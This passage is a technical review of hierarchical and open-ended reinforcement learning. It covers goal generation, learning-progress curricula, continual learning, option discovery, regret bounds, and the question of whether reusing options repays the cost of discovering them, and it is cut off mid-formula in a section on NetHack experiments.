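The definition does not specify where the goals come from. If the environment supplies them, Sigaud and colleagues call the agent *extrinsic*. If the agent generates all of them itself, it is *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". An agent that generates its own goals but also lets other agents influence them is *teachable*. A teachable agent should find it easier to remain open-ended, because others can suggest goals it would not have discovered alone.

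According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), an autotelic agent has to learn to represent, generate, select and achieve its own goals, and building one remains a major open challenge. Many such agents discover goals by accident. For example, a robot that knocks over a cup while reaching for something else can store "cup on its side" as a goal. Sigaud and colleagues report that the most efficient methods choose goals at the edge of what the agent has already achieved, which should lead it to discover more goals by accident.

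An agent can set its own goals and still not be open-ended, since it may choose from the same short list forever. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) also points out that designers of these agents still build in the signal that defines progress, which may be prediction error, novelty or learning progress.

### Learning progress as a test of learnability

Nobody can know in advance how much practice a goal will take, but a learner can check whether recent practice has helped. *Learning progress* is the rate at which competence on a goal changes. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, measure competence by P(g, t), the probability that the agent achieves goal g after t episodes of training. Progress over the next k episodes is

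LP(g) = P(g, t + k) − P(g, t)

Since the agent can't observe its future competence, it uses the change over the last k episodes as an estimate. Many methods take the absolute value of this change, so that the agent also practices goals it is forgetting.

In this invented example, a learner divides its practice among five goals in proportion to absolute learning progress. For comparison, the last column shows a score based on difficulty.

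| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Absolute progress | Share of practice | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 58% | 0.95 |
| Place a table | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 38% | 0.80 |
| Guess a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Collect a diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The difficulty score is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the current success rate. *Actor-Curator* (2026) derives this formula as the average size of the training signal on pass-or-fail problems. The score is highest at a success rate of 50%, so it favors the coin toss, at which nobody can improve. Learning progress avoids this mistake if the success rates are estimated accurately. If each estimate came from only 20 attempts, chance alone would make the two estimates for the coin toss differ by about 0.13 on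 average, almost as much as the real progress on the pickaxe.

The diamond shows a more serious weakness. The learner has never collected one, so its record gives no basis for choosing the goal or giving up on it. Gaven and colleagues' agent gets around this by choosing some goals at random. It chooses all of its goals this way at the start, and the share then falls to a fifth.

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that practising the goal with the most expected progress is optimal if three conditions hold: all goals matter equally, practising one has no immediate effect on the others, and it has no effect on how well later practice works. Goals that share structure violate at least one of the last two conditions. Suppose an hour on the pickaxe raises success at that goal by 0.15 and changes nothing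 else, while an hour on navigation raises success at navigation by 0.02 and at each of three other goals by 0.10. Navigation adds 0.32 in total, but a learner that looks only at each goal's own progress will choose the pickaxe.

Pappalardo and colleagues therefore ask a language model, before training starts, which goals are likely to help with which others. Their method gives extra weight to progress on goals that should help with many unsolved ones, and estimates whether a goal the learner rarely achieves is worth practising directly yet. They tested it on 256 goals in Craftax, each described in text. When they trained for a single target, the method made substantial progress on targets where ordinary learning progress achieved little or nothing. When all goals counted, the gains were modest for a learner limited to single-step actions and larger for one that could call learned behaviours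 as subroutines. This is expected if subroutines make earlier learning more useful for later goals.

A large set of goals also makes competence hard to measure. Testing every goal regularly takes a lot of time, but updating a goal's estimate only after practising it misses any improvement that came from practising other goals. MAGELLAN trains a language model to predict the agent's success from the wording of a goal, so a result on one goal also changes the estimates for similar goals. In a text-based world called Little-Zoo, it was the only method tested that let the agent master all of a large and changing set of goals.

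*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) suggests measuring progress after the agent has had time to adapt to the goal. This measure would be closer to N(t, T), because even if the learner still fails at a goal initially, it may now learn that goal much faster than before.

### Multi-task learning, curricula and continual learning

Several established research problems resemble a stream of new goals. In *multi-task learning*, the designer fixes a set of goals, or a probability distribution over them, and the learner tries to raise its average success. The set can be enormous. Hughes and colleagues count 25 billion possible task variants in the world where AdA trains. But the distribution doesn't change, so a sufficiently capable learner could eventually stop benefiting from practice.

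A *curriculum towards a fixed target* changes the learner's goals over time, but only to improve its final performance on that target. In Pappalardo and colleagues' formulation, every task has a weight, and a curriculum is good if the weighted sum of the learner's performance is high at the end of training. If "collect a diamond" has all the weight, collecting wood is worth practising only because it leads to diamonds, and the curriculum has succeeded once the learner collects them reliably.

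*Continual reinforcement learning* comes closest, because learning never ends. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) treats learning as a search through a set of behaviours called a *basis*. For a neural network, the basis could be every possible setting of its weights, with gradient descent moving the agent from one setting to another. Some agents eventually settle on one member of the basis and behave that way forever. A problem is continual if none of the best agents ever settles.

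Their example is a grid world that switches at random among several problems, each with its own walls and rewards. The chance of a switch is 0.001 at each step, and the agent can't see which problem is active. Each member of the basis depends only on the agent's current position, so none suits all the problems. In an experiment with ten problems, Abel and colleagues compared two versions of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values. The version with a constant step size kept adjusting and received more reward than the version whose step size shrank to zero.

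The agent in this world never stops learning, but it meets nothing new after it has seen all ten problems. Sigaud and colleagues make this objection and add that a learner able to remember all the solutions could stop learning. Abel and colleagues' own theorem supports the objection by showing that a continual problem generally stops being continual under a different choice of basis. If the basis includes behaviours that infer which problem is active from recent experience, the best agent may settle on one of them. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, notes that changing the learning rule can have the same effect. Abel and colleagues reply that the choice of basis is not arbitrary in practice, since memory and computation limit what a designer can build.

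Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* starts from these limits. As Lewandowski and colleagues describe it, the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution and should keep updating an approximate one. For example, an agent that can store only three of the ten solutions in the switching world will have to keep relearning the others. Klissarov and colleagues add that a world with fixed laws can still seem to change to an agent that keeps only a compressed summary of its history.

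A bounded agent in a big world always has a reason to keep learning, but it may be relearning what it has forgotten. Reusable options could still help such an agent because they store useful behaviour compactly. Hierarchy can therefore help without endless novelty, and a small set of recurring problems may allow more reuse than a stream of new ones.

### What goals can share

Klissarov and colleagues expect goals to share structure. That structure can take several forms, some of which help a flat agent as much as a hierarchical one.

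Two goals share dynamics if they have the same states and actions and each action has the same effects under both, so only the rewards differ. Suppose an agent has learned one skill for collecting wood and another for collecting water. For each possible first move, it has also estimated how much of each material it will gather if it then follows each skill. Now suppose it gets two new goals. The first gives a reward of 1 for each unit of either material, and the second gives 1 per unit of wood and 2 per unit of water.

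| First move, then skill | Wood | Water | Value if water pays 1 | Value if water pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then wood skill | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Right, then wood skill | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Left, then water skill | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Right, then water skill | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The agent goes left for the first new goal and right for the second, without any further practice. At the next step, it compares all the combinations again. Klissarov and colleagues describe this method, *generalized policy improvement*, and its guarantee that, if the estimates are accurate, the resulting behaviour is at least as good in every state as the best of the old skills. The method works only if the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones, so this table would be no use for a goal that rewards iron. The method doesn't need options, because it chooses a single action at every step. It becomes hierarchical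 when a high-level policy chooses the weights and keeps them for a while, as in a system called the option keyboard.

**Sub-problems that recur.** Two goals share a sub-problem if good solutions to both include a stretch that starts in the same kind of situation and ends under the same condition. What comes afterwards must also depend only on that condition, not on how the agent met it. For example, a household robot may have to fetch a cup from the kitchen and close a window in the study, with a closed door in the way each time. Both errands contain the problem of getting from "in front of a closed door" to "door open". Once the door is open, it doesn't matter which way the robot turned the handle, so one option serves both errands.

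If the robot must carry a full tray through the door, the last part of the definition fails. The robot can't put down the tray to use its usual method, because what it does with its hands at the door affects the rest of the errand. Klissarov and colleagues note that a rigid door-opening skill can fail on a door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. A policy working with single actions might discover that movement.

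**Prerequisite chains.** One goal is a prerequisite of another if every way of achieving the second passes through the first. In Crafter, mining stone requires a pickaxe, and the pickaxe requires the table and wood. Suppose a goal needs five such steps in a row. A beginner who completes each step 10% of the time will reach the goal about once in 100,000 attempts. A learner that completes each of the first four steps 95% of the time and the last one 10% of the time will reach it about once in 12. Getting better at the earlier steps can thus make a hopeless goal learnable, even if the learner has never practised that goal directly.

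Pappalardo and colleagues use a looser relation. In their graph, an arrow from one goal to another means that learning the first would improve performance on the second or make practice on it more productive. This includes cases where the first goal is helpful but not necessary. For example, practising on a bicycle may help someone learn to ride a motorcycle, but many people learn without it.

Two tasks share agent-centred features if the agent can describe its situation in both with the same terms, and if its actions affect those terms in the same way. In Crafter, a skill for walking to column 12, row 40 because a tree once stood there will be useless on the next round's map, but a skill for moving left when the nearest tree is to the left and harvesting it when it is directly ahead works on both maps. Klissarov and colleagues call such options *portable*, since their policies, starting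 conditions and endings all depend on agent-centred features. In a related method, the agent translates a new situation into one it knows. If a room is the mirror image of a familiar one, for example, the agent can swap left and right and use the old option.

Portable skills leave out anything tied to a particular place. The tree rule gives no direction when no tree is in view, so the agent still has to explore each map. The rule also fails if the features omit something important, such as a lake between the agent and the tree.

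### Hard cases

A learner can perfectly predict that it will be given a coin toss as a goal, but it can't master that goal. Its learning progress on the coin toss is zero, as it is on the diamond, so it can't tell from this record alone which goal is impossible and which is premature. It can tell them apart only after it has learned the diamond's prerequisites, when its success at the diamond begins to rise and its success at the coin toss stays at 50%. A stream of goals can include some impossible ones and still suit a hierarchical learner, but the learner will waste practice on them until it gives up.

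Repeated goals are harder to detect. For example, a learner might have only two goals and too little capacity for both. While it practises one, its success on the other falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and then it switches. Its absolute learning progress stays positive forever, even though its goals never change. The measure shows only that practice has an effect, so the learner needs something else to tell whether a goal is new. *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a method that scores each goal by a weighted sum of uncertainty, learning progress and novelty. This only partly solves the problem, because a goal with no novelty can still score highly if its learning progress is high enough.

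A new goal may also have nothing in common with earlier ones. Suppose a learner has to open a series of locks, each with its own random four-digit code. Every lock is new, and the learner can master each by trying up to 10,000 codes. The codes are unrelated, so the hundredth lock takes as many tries on average as the first. But if the learner also has to control a robotic hand, it can reuse the movement that sets a dial to a given digit, which may save most of the effort of learning to open a lock. So whether two goals share structure depends on the level at which one compares their solutions. The locks require the same low-level skills and differ only in the order in which the learner has to use them.

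### Novelty against reuse

The practice measure gives a rough way to express how much a new goal shares with old ones:

shared fraction = 1 − N(t, T) / N(0, T)

The shared fraction compares the practice that an experienced learner needs with what a beginner needs. For the table that took 500 attempts at first and 100 later, it is 0.8. If the fraction is 1, the learner can already achieve the goal and has nothing to learn. If it is 0, the learner's earlier skills don't reduce the practice needed, and a hierarchy gains nothing from reusing them.

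Between these extremes, small amounts of novelty make a large difference. Suppose a goal has ten sub-problems in a row, and the learner solves a familiar one 95% of the time and an unfamiliar one 10% of the time. It will achieve the goal on about 60% of attempts if every sub-problem is familiar, 6% if one is unfamiliar, and 0.7% if two are. If all ten are unfamiliar, it will succeed once in ten billion attempts. A learner that gets feedback only at the end therefore needs goals in which nearly everything is familiar.

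New combinations of old skills can provide a lot of novelty, but not a lasting supply. Ten skills can form 100,000 different sequences of five. A flat agent that memorises whole solutions could cope with ten recurring problems but would struggle with 100,000, while a hierarchical agent would have to learn only the ten skills and how to order them. This may be the best case for hierarchy. The novelty eventually runs out, much as it does in counting to N, because once the high-level policy can handle any sequence, another sequence gives it nothing to learn. Lasting novelty also requires new skills or new kinds of goals, as in Sigaud and colleagues' second-order problems.

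Novelty and reuse can coexist indefinitely if goals build on one another. Suppose three successive goals would take a beginner 500, 5,000 and 50,000 attempts. If the learner has mastered everything before each goal arrives, each may take it only 100 attempts, so the shared fraction rises from 0.8 to 0.98 and then to 0.998. A learner frozen at the start would find each goal harder than the last, as novelty requires, while one that kept learning would always have a manageable amount left to learn. Neither Hughes and colleagues' definition nor Sigaud and colleagues' requires goals to build on one another, so whether they do depends on the environment.

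## The argument that related goals repay a hierarchy, premise by premise

An agent that builds a hierarchy spends experience on finding options early in order to save experience on later goals. For this to be a good investment in an open-ended setting, five premises have to hold:

1. The goals share parts that the agent can reuse.
2. The agent can find those parts at a bearable cost.
3. Having them makes later goals cheaper.
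4. The goal stream is long enough for the savings to repay the cost.
5. No simpler method captures the same sharing.

In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) says an abstraction should allow near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to construct, and reduce the time an agent needs for planning or learning. A set of options could meet all three criteria and still not be worth constructing, because the agent has too few later goals or because a flat agent could have shared the same knowledge across goals.

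### The break-even sum

The discovery cost C is the experience an agent spends on finding and learning its options. Let f be the number of steps a flat agent needs to learn each goal, and h the number a hierarchical agent needs once it has its options. The hierarchical agent saves f − h steps per goal, so it recovers its investment after

C / (f − h)

goals. Take some invented figures: C = 1,000,000, f = 50,000 and h = 10,000. The agent saves 40,000 steps per goal and breaks even after 25 goals.

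Novel goals usually require some new skills, so discovery rarely happens only once. If the agent spends a further d steps on new options for each goal, the break-even point becomes C / (f − h − d). With d = 30,000, the saving falls to 10,000 steps per goal and the agent needs 100 goals to break even. With d = 40,000, it saves nothing and never breaks even, however many goals it meets. An open-ended setting provides an endless supply of goals, but their novelty keeps d above zero, which reduces the saving on each one.

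Klissarov and colleagues weigh the experience an agent needs against computation and final performance. They expect that hierarchical agents will typically give up some performance to learn from less data. An agent that consults a large language model before every choice of skill might break even in experience after 25 goals but never in computation.

### That the goals share parts

Theorists who study hierarchy mostly assume that tasks share parts, and then work out what follows. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, state this assumption precisely by dividing the states into regions. Inside a region, every action has the same effect in every task. Only the effects at the exits, which lead from one region to another, vary between tasks. In one of their examples, an agent crosses four rooms separated by gates, and each task has its own pattern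 of open and closed gates. The walk to a gate is the same in every task, so it makes sense to define an option for each exit that starts at an entrance to the room and ends at the exit.

An agent can use such repetition to reduce its *regret*, the total reward it loses while learning compared with following the best policy from the start. In 2020, Zheng Wen and colleagues proved a bound on regret for problems with repeated sub-problems. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises the bound as replacing the size of the whole state space with the size of a sub-problem. In a building of 100 identical nine-cell rooms, for example, the bound would depend on nine cells instead of 900. But Chua and colleagues point out that Wen's learner must already know how the building divides into rooms and which rooms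 are equivalent.

A hierarchy helps less when sub-problems share only some of their structure. In an earlier lower bound by Robert and colleagues (2023), the number of samples a hierarchical learner needs is proportional to the number of sub-problems. Jonsson and colleagues avoid this factor by assuming that actions have the same effects in every sub-problem, so practice on one also teaches the agent about the others. If ten sub-problems each had their own dynamics, the agent would need about ten times as much experience.

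The definition of open-endedness does not guarantee any of this overlap, and assuming overlap where there is none can hurt an agent's performance. Brunskill and Li (2015), in *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, discuss *negative transfer*, in which an agent with prior knowledge does worse than one without it. An agent that mistakes a new task for an old one may never visit the states where the new task gives its rewards.

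The premise is most likely to hold for low-level skills, like the hand movement that helps with every lock whatever its code. It is less likely to hold for higher-level skills, such as laying a table, which may help with a few goals and hinder the agent on others. Goals in most streams will therefore share some skills, but whether they share enough depends on how much of the learning for each goal happens at the levels where skills recur.

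### That the agent can afford to find them

Discovering options can take more experience than solving a single task with a flat agent, so Brunskill and Li's *PAC-Inspired Option Discovery in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2014) considers the agent's whole lifetime. It gives the first formal analysis of how much experience an agent with options needs, quantifies the saving over many tasks, and derives a discovery algorithm designed to minimise the total experience needed. Chua and colleagues object that such earlier analyses either leave out where the skills come from or require an impractical amount of computation.

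Their own method uses a set of practice tasks to discover the exits. The agent solves every task but learns the effect of every action in every state for only one of them. This avoids the brute-force approach of learning all those effects for every task and looking for differences. The agent then uses what Chua and colleagues call *optimistic imagination*. Suppose a gate was closed in the first task and open in the second. The agent plans the first task again as if the gate were open. If this imagined plan earns more reward, the agent tries it out, finds that the gate behaves differently, and records an exit.

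With T tasks, S states, A actions and K exits, the leading term in the learning effort is proportional to TKS, compared with TS²A for brute force. For 1,000 states, four actions and 20 exits, that is 200 times less. These terms dominate when differences between tasks are small and hard to detect. The full bound also includes a one-off term proportional to S⁴A, which is 4 trillion in this example. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual effort may be far lower, but it doesn't establish that discovery takes little effort.

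The guarantee also depends on the practice tasks. Each exit must make a noticeable difference to the reward in at least one of them, and while some exits remain undiscovered, borrowing their behaviour from other tasks must improve the imagined plan for some task. A designer can choose tasks that meet these conditions, but in an open-ended stream, the early goals may never require an exit that later goals depend on. The agent would then have to discover that exit later, as part of d.

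The agent must also learn the options' policies. One approach is to learn all the options first and then learn to choose among them. *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2023) includes a bound on the regret of a method of this type. According to *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (Drappo, Restelli and Metelli, 2024), the method's regret grows with the number of episodes to the power of 2/3, whereas the best flat methods achieve the square root. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million episodes would be 10,000 for this method and 1,000 for the best flat methods.

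Drappo and colleagues recover the square root by alternating. The agent trains the high-level policy while its options stay fixed, then trains the options while the high-level policy stays fixed, and doubles the length of the phases each time. They divide the resulting bound by the regret that no flat method can avoid on the hardest problems of the same size. Apart from constants and logarithms, the ratio is at most

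c₁ √(Od / AH) + c₂ √(Oα³)

Here O is the number of options, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, d (in this formula only) the number of choices the high-level policy makes in an episode, and α the longest option's share of the episode. Hierarchy has the advantage if the ratio is below 1. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the agent has 17 actions, its five options last 50 steps on average and 100 at most, and c₁ and c₂ are both 1. The ratio is then about 0.15.

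But 1 is the lowest value these coefficients can take. They grow when training rarely reaches the situations that matter for the best policy, and if both are 10, the ratio is about 1.5 and the advantage is gone. The comparison also favours hierarchy less obviously, because the problems that are hardest for a flat method may not have a useful hierarchy.

Drappo and colleagues must also assume that the best way to carry out an option on its own is part of the best solution to the whole task. Their example is a taxi, whose best route between two points is the same whether or not the driver considers the rest of the job. The assumption fails for the robot with a full tray at a closed door.

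Jonsson and colleagues need a similar guarantee for an algorithm that trains both levels in parallel. They require that any option policy nearly as good as the best one for its sub-problem also leaves the agent in nearly the same places as the best one and collects nearly the same reward from the task. Suppose an option earns 1 for reaching one door and 0.99 for reaching another. A policy that always goes to the second door is almost perfect on the sub-problem, but it leaves the agent in the wrong place for the high-level policy.

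When the conditions hold and rewards are sparse, their bound is smaller than the comparable flat algorithm's by a factor equal to the number of high-level states, which is 100 for a building with 100 rooms. With more frequent rewards, the bound is smaller only if the number of high-level states exceeds the square of the sub-problem's length, so ten-step sub-problems would require more than 100 rooms. The agent also has to know the rooms and sub-problems in advance, and it aims for the best hierarchical policy, which may be worse than the best flat one. Every example that Jonsson and colleagues know to satisfy their conditions has options that always end in one particular state.

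So discovery is provably manageable only with well-chosen practice tasks or a supplied decomposition. As a practical alternative, Klissarov and colleagues recommend reducing the work of discovery by getting options from existing datasets or foundation models. If this cut C from 1,000,000 to 100,000 steps in the original example, the agent would recover the steps spent on discovery by its third goal. This makes hierarchy more attractive but weakens its connection with open-endedness, since even a short list of goals would then be enough.

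### That options make later goals cheaper

In the standard setting, some policy that chooses one action at a time always does at least as well as any policy that uses options, so a hierarchy can't raise the best achievable reward. Its value has to come from faster learning or planning.

Options can also slow learning. Klissarov and colleagues, citing Nicholas Jong and colleagues (2008), report that badly matched options can lead to extremely poor exploration and that an agent restricted to them may be unable to behave optimally.

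Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, explain how options can either speed up or slow down learning. An important quantity in their bounds is the *diameter*, the average time an agent needs to travel by the quickest route between the two states that are farthest apart. Long options reduce the number of decisions, but they can increase the diameter by making some states slower to reach.

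They illustrate this with an empty square grid, d cells wide, in which the agent must reach a target. Each of four options repeats a move in one direction and is equally likely to stop after any number of steps from 1 to m. For large grids, the ratio between the regret bounds with and without options is at most about

(1 + 2m²/d) √(2/(m + 1))

The first factor reflects the larger diameter, and the second reflects the smaller number of decisions. On a grid 100 cells wide, options of up to four steps give a ratio of 0.83, a modest improvement. Options of up to 20 steps give 2.8, so the bound is almost three times as large as without options. The best maximum length grows roughly with the square root of the grid's width.

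If each option instead moves exactly m steps and cannot stop early, the agent can still reach the target as quickly as before from any cell. But reaching a neighbouring cell may now take a long detour, and the diameter grows by a factor of about m². Fruit and Lazaric found no value of m for which their condition for faster learning holds. Options can therefore include everything an optimal policy needs and still make that policy harder to learn.

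More generally, Fruit and Lazaric give a sufficient condition for options to help. It assumes that the options permit optimal behaviour, are no more numerous than the actions, and have a maximum duration that is not too long. If the options leave the diameter unchanged, the regret bound improves when every option lasts more than four steps on average; if they double the diameter, every option must last more than nine. The comparison is between upper bounds, so actual regret may behave differently. If options can loop and have no maximum duration, the bound eventually becomes worse than the flat one. Fruit and Lazaric leave open whether this reflects a real weakness or just their method of proof.

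Chua and colleagues proved the largest advantage, using a tree in which each step leads to one of two branches. Every leaf gives the agent a 50% chance of reaching a room with exits, except for one special leaf with a slightly higher chance. Only one exit gives a reward, and which one varies from task to task. An agent that knows the hierarchy knows the special leaf and only has to find out which exit gives the reward. An agent without this knowledge has to search the leaves, and its regret is larger by a factor of at least about 2^(W/2), where W is the region's width, meaning the maximum number of steps needed to cross it. For a width of 20, this factor is about 1,000.

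Chua and colleagues designed this family of tasks to show how large the gap can be, and they gave the hierarchical agent perfect routes that it did not have to learn. The result shows that options can make a nearly hopeless search easy, but not how often a new goal will resemble the tree. On the plain grid, a good choice of options saved about a sixth. In the break-even sum, f − h could be almost all of f, a small part of it, or negative.

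### That the stream is long enough

An endless stream seems to satisfy this premise automatically, but a long run also gives flaws in the options more time to accumulate. Fruit and Lazaric split the regret of an agent with a fixed set of options into two terms:

regret over T steps = regret from learning to choose among the options + T × (ρ* − ρ*ₒ)

Here ρ* is the best average reward per step that any policy can earn, and ρ*ₒ is the best that a policy limited to the options can earn. The difference is the average reward the agent loses per step by being limited to its options, even after it has learned to choose among them perfectly.

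In this invented example, options halve an agent's regret from learning, which grows with the square root of time, but reduce its reward by 0.001 per step.

| Steps | Flat agent's regret | Hierarchical agent: learning | Hierarchical agent: what options can't express | Hierarchical agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 25 million | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
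| 100 million | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |

The hierarchical agent is ahead for the first 25 million steps and then falls further and further behind. Chua and colleagues' bound includes a similar term that grows with every episode, although it disappears if their agent has perfect routes and movement within each region is deterministic. Fruit and Lazaric's split applies to a single problem that never ends. In a stream of novel goals, the loss could be worse, because options that suited the early goals may suit later ones less and less.

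An agent can eliminate the second term by keeping single-step actions among its choices, as in Sutton and colleagues' original framework. But the learning term in Fruit and Lazaric's bound grows with the square root of the number of choices. Adding 17 actions to four options multiplies that term by about 2.3, which would more than cancel the halving in the table. The agent could instead keep learning new options, but each one would take more experience to learn.

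New options also enlarge the library, which makes each choice harder. In the earlier example from Drappo and colleagues, the ratio was 0.15 with five options. It rises with the square root of the number of options and reaches 1 at about 230, assuming the new options last as long as the old ones. In practice, the effect may appear with far fewer options. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) found that an agent choosing one option at a time in NetHack did worse as its options increased from two to five.

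These bounds treat every option as a separate choice that the agent must learn about from scratch. In practice, most options can start only in certain states, so an agent with 1,000 options may have to compare only a few at a time. Klissarov and colleagues also describe ways of labelling options, for example by their goals, so that what an agent learns about one option carries over to similar ones. A large library can therefore be manageable, but the agent has to learn how to organise it as well as which options to include.

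An agent must also decide when to look for something new. Brunskill and Li studied this decision for an agent that meets a sequence of tasks, each belonging to one of finitely many types. The agent can't tell in advance whether it has seen a task's type before. It can explore the task fully, which reveals the type but wastes effort if the type is familiar, or it can rely on what it already knows, which leads to a small loss if the type is familiar and a very large one if it is new. They compare this to collecting coupons when the collector has to pay to look at each one.

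If the agent knows how rare the rarest type is, it can fully explore the early tasks and then stop exploring. When the rarest type makes up 1% of tasks, Brunskill and Li's formula gives about 760 fully explored tasks for 95% confidence of having seen every type. Without this knowledge, the agent can explore the t-th task with probability 1/√t, which is 100% for the first task, 10% at task 100 and 1% at task 10,000. It then fully explores about 200 of the first 10,000 tasks, and on average it mistakes each type for a familiar one at most about 100 times before discovering it. The total loss, compared with an agent that always knows whether a task is new, grows with the square root of the number of tasks. Brunskill and Li proved that no method can do better in general, up to constant factors. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the order of the tasks.

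All of this assumes a finite number of types. Suppose one task in ten is always of a new type. By task 10,000, the agent explores only 1% of tasks, so it will miss 99% of the new types when they first appear. To keep detecting new types, it would have to keep exploring at a steady rate, and d should include this ongoing exploration. The method also reuses models of whole tasks, not options, so it would treat a new combination of familiar parts as an entirely new task.

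Hierarchy is more useful when goals build on one another. Suppose that h + d stays at 50,000 steps while f starts at 50,000 and rises by 10,000 with each goal, because each solution takes longer to find from scratch. The agent saves nothing on the first goal, 10,000 steps on the second and 20,000 on the third, and it recovers the initial million steps at the fifteenth. With the same d of 40,000 but a constant f, it never recovered them. The number of goals therefore matters less than whether the steps needed to learn new skills rise more slowly than the steps needed to do without them.

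### That no simpler method would do

The comparison so far favors the hierarchical agent because it assumes that the flat agent learns every goal from scratch. A flat agent with a single large goal-conditioned network can also transfer knowledge from one goal to the next. Suppose this reduces f from 50,000 to 15,000 steps, while h stays at 10,000. The hierarchical agent then saves only 5,000 steps per goal and needs 200 goals to break even, instead of 25, not counting any steps spent learning new skills. If f falls to 10,000, the hierarchical agent never breaks even.

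Some of the evidence for hierarchy is open to this objection. Klissarov and colleagues support the use of hierarchical methods in open-ended games by citing a goal-conditioned policy that trained on many different tasks and learned to adapt to new ones about as quickly as people do. They count the training method as part of the hierarchical tradition because it arranges goals into a curriculum. But the agent itself is flat if the environment supplies the goal and the policy chooses one action at a time.

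The theory has a similar gap. According to Jonsson and colleagues, the algorithm in Wen and colleagues' result doesn't learn a hierarchical policy, so its advantage comes from knowing which parts of the problem repeat. In Chua and colleagues' tree, only one of the two agents knows the special leaf from earlier tasks. A flat network trained on those tasks might also have learned the route to that leaf. The factor of 1,000 measures the benefit of knowing the route, and options are only one way to store it.

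There are still reasons to expect options to help. A flat agent often explores by varying its individual actions, which can disrupt a route it already knows. If it deviates at random on one step in ten, it will follow a 20-step route exactly only about 12% of the time. An agent with an option for the route can follow it to the end and explore from there. Klissarov and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Létourneau and colleagues (2023) that an agent without temporally extended actions can incur additional regret in some restricted continual-learning settings.

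A network that stores everything in the same weights may also lose old behaviour as it learns new goals. An agent can protect a behaviour by storing it as a separate option and leaving it unchanged, but then the option can't benefit from later experience. Updating the option may disrupt whatever depends on it.

A fair test would give the hierarchical and flat learners the same earlier goals, the same amount of practice and the same information about how the goals divide into parts. The comparisons by Fruit and Lazaric, Chua and colleagues, Drappo and colleagues, and Jonsson and colleagues all give the hierarchical learner options, routes or a decomposition that the flat learner lacks. They prove that structure helps an agent that has it, which supports the premise that later goals become easier to learn. Experiments would have to determine whether the agent needs options to exploit that structure.

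## What experiments show about hierarchical and flat agents

A hierarchical agent can outperform a flat one without reusing any skills on a new goal. It may find rewards sooner, or its designers may have given it extra information. Most experiments comparing the two use one fixed task. They can show whether options speed up learning, but not whether reusing those options on later goals saves more training than finding them required.

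### Where the early advantage came from

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, investigated the cause of what was then one of hierarchy's clearest successes. In four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle aside to reach a target, push a small block to a target, or do the same in a maze. Over 10 million steps, the hierarchical agents often succeeded, while flat agents made almost no progress. In the best of these hierarchies, the high-level policy picked a nearby position every ten steps, and a goal-conditioned policy moved the robot's joints to reach it.

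A hierarchical agent might do well because its decisions are easier to learn from, or because it collects better experience. To separate these explanations, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent on experience that was 70% its own and 30% from the hierarchical agent. The shadow agent performed about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the corridor, provided it learned from rewards summed over several steps. A flat policy could therefore learn the behaviour once another agent had discovered it.

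The researchers then gave flat agents two simple ways to explore. One method trains one policy to earn the reward and a second to reach random positions, and every few steps it picks at random which policy controls the robot. The other switches at random among five policies that all pursue the reward. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks.

This counts against the premise that no simpler method would work. But both methods keep one policy in control for several steps, as an option does, so the results suggest that the agents did not need a learned high-level policy, though extended behaviour may still have been useful. Nachum and colleagues also point out that they did not test transfer to other tasks, the benefit that matters most in an open-ended setting.

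### NetHack over billions of steps

Ten million steps is very little training by current standards. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, note that flat agents routinely train on billions of steps, while hierarchical ones have typically trained on millions. Hierarchical agents are harder to scale partly for engineering reasons. Graphics processors work fastest when they apply the same computation to many copies of a game, but at any moment a hierarchical agent may be running a different option, with a different reward, in each copy.

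Scalable Option Learning (SOL) puts the high-level policy and all the options into one network, with an extra input that identifies the policy in control. Each copy of the game tracks its current option, and the learner computes the returns for all the policies in a single pass. In NetHack, SOL processes 43,000 steps per second, and a comparable flat agent processes 50,000. SOL is about 35 times faster than the fastest of four earlier hierarchical methods, which processes 1,200 steps per second and would take more than nine months to complete 30 billion steps.

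SOL trains both levels at once. The high-level policy chooses an option and how many steps to run it for, and learns from the task reward collected in the meantime. Each option has its own reward and learns to maximise it as if it would stay in control indefinitely. Since another option usually takes over after some number of steps n, the agent estimates what the first option would have gone on to earn:

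target = R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV(s′)

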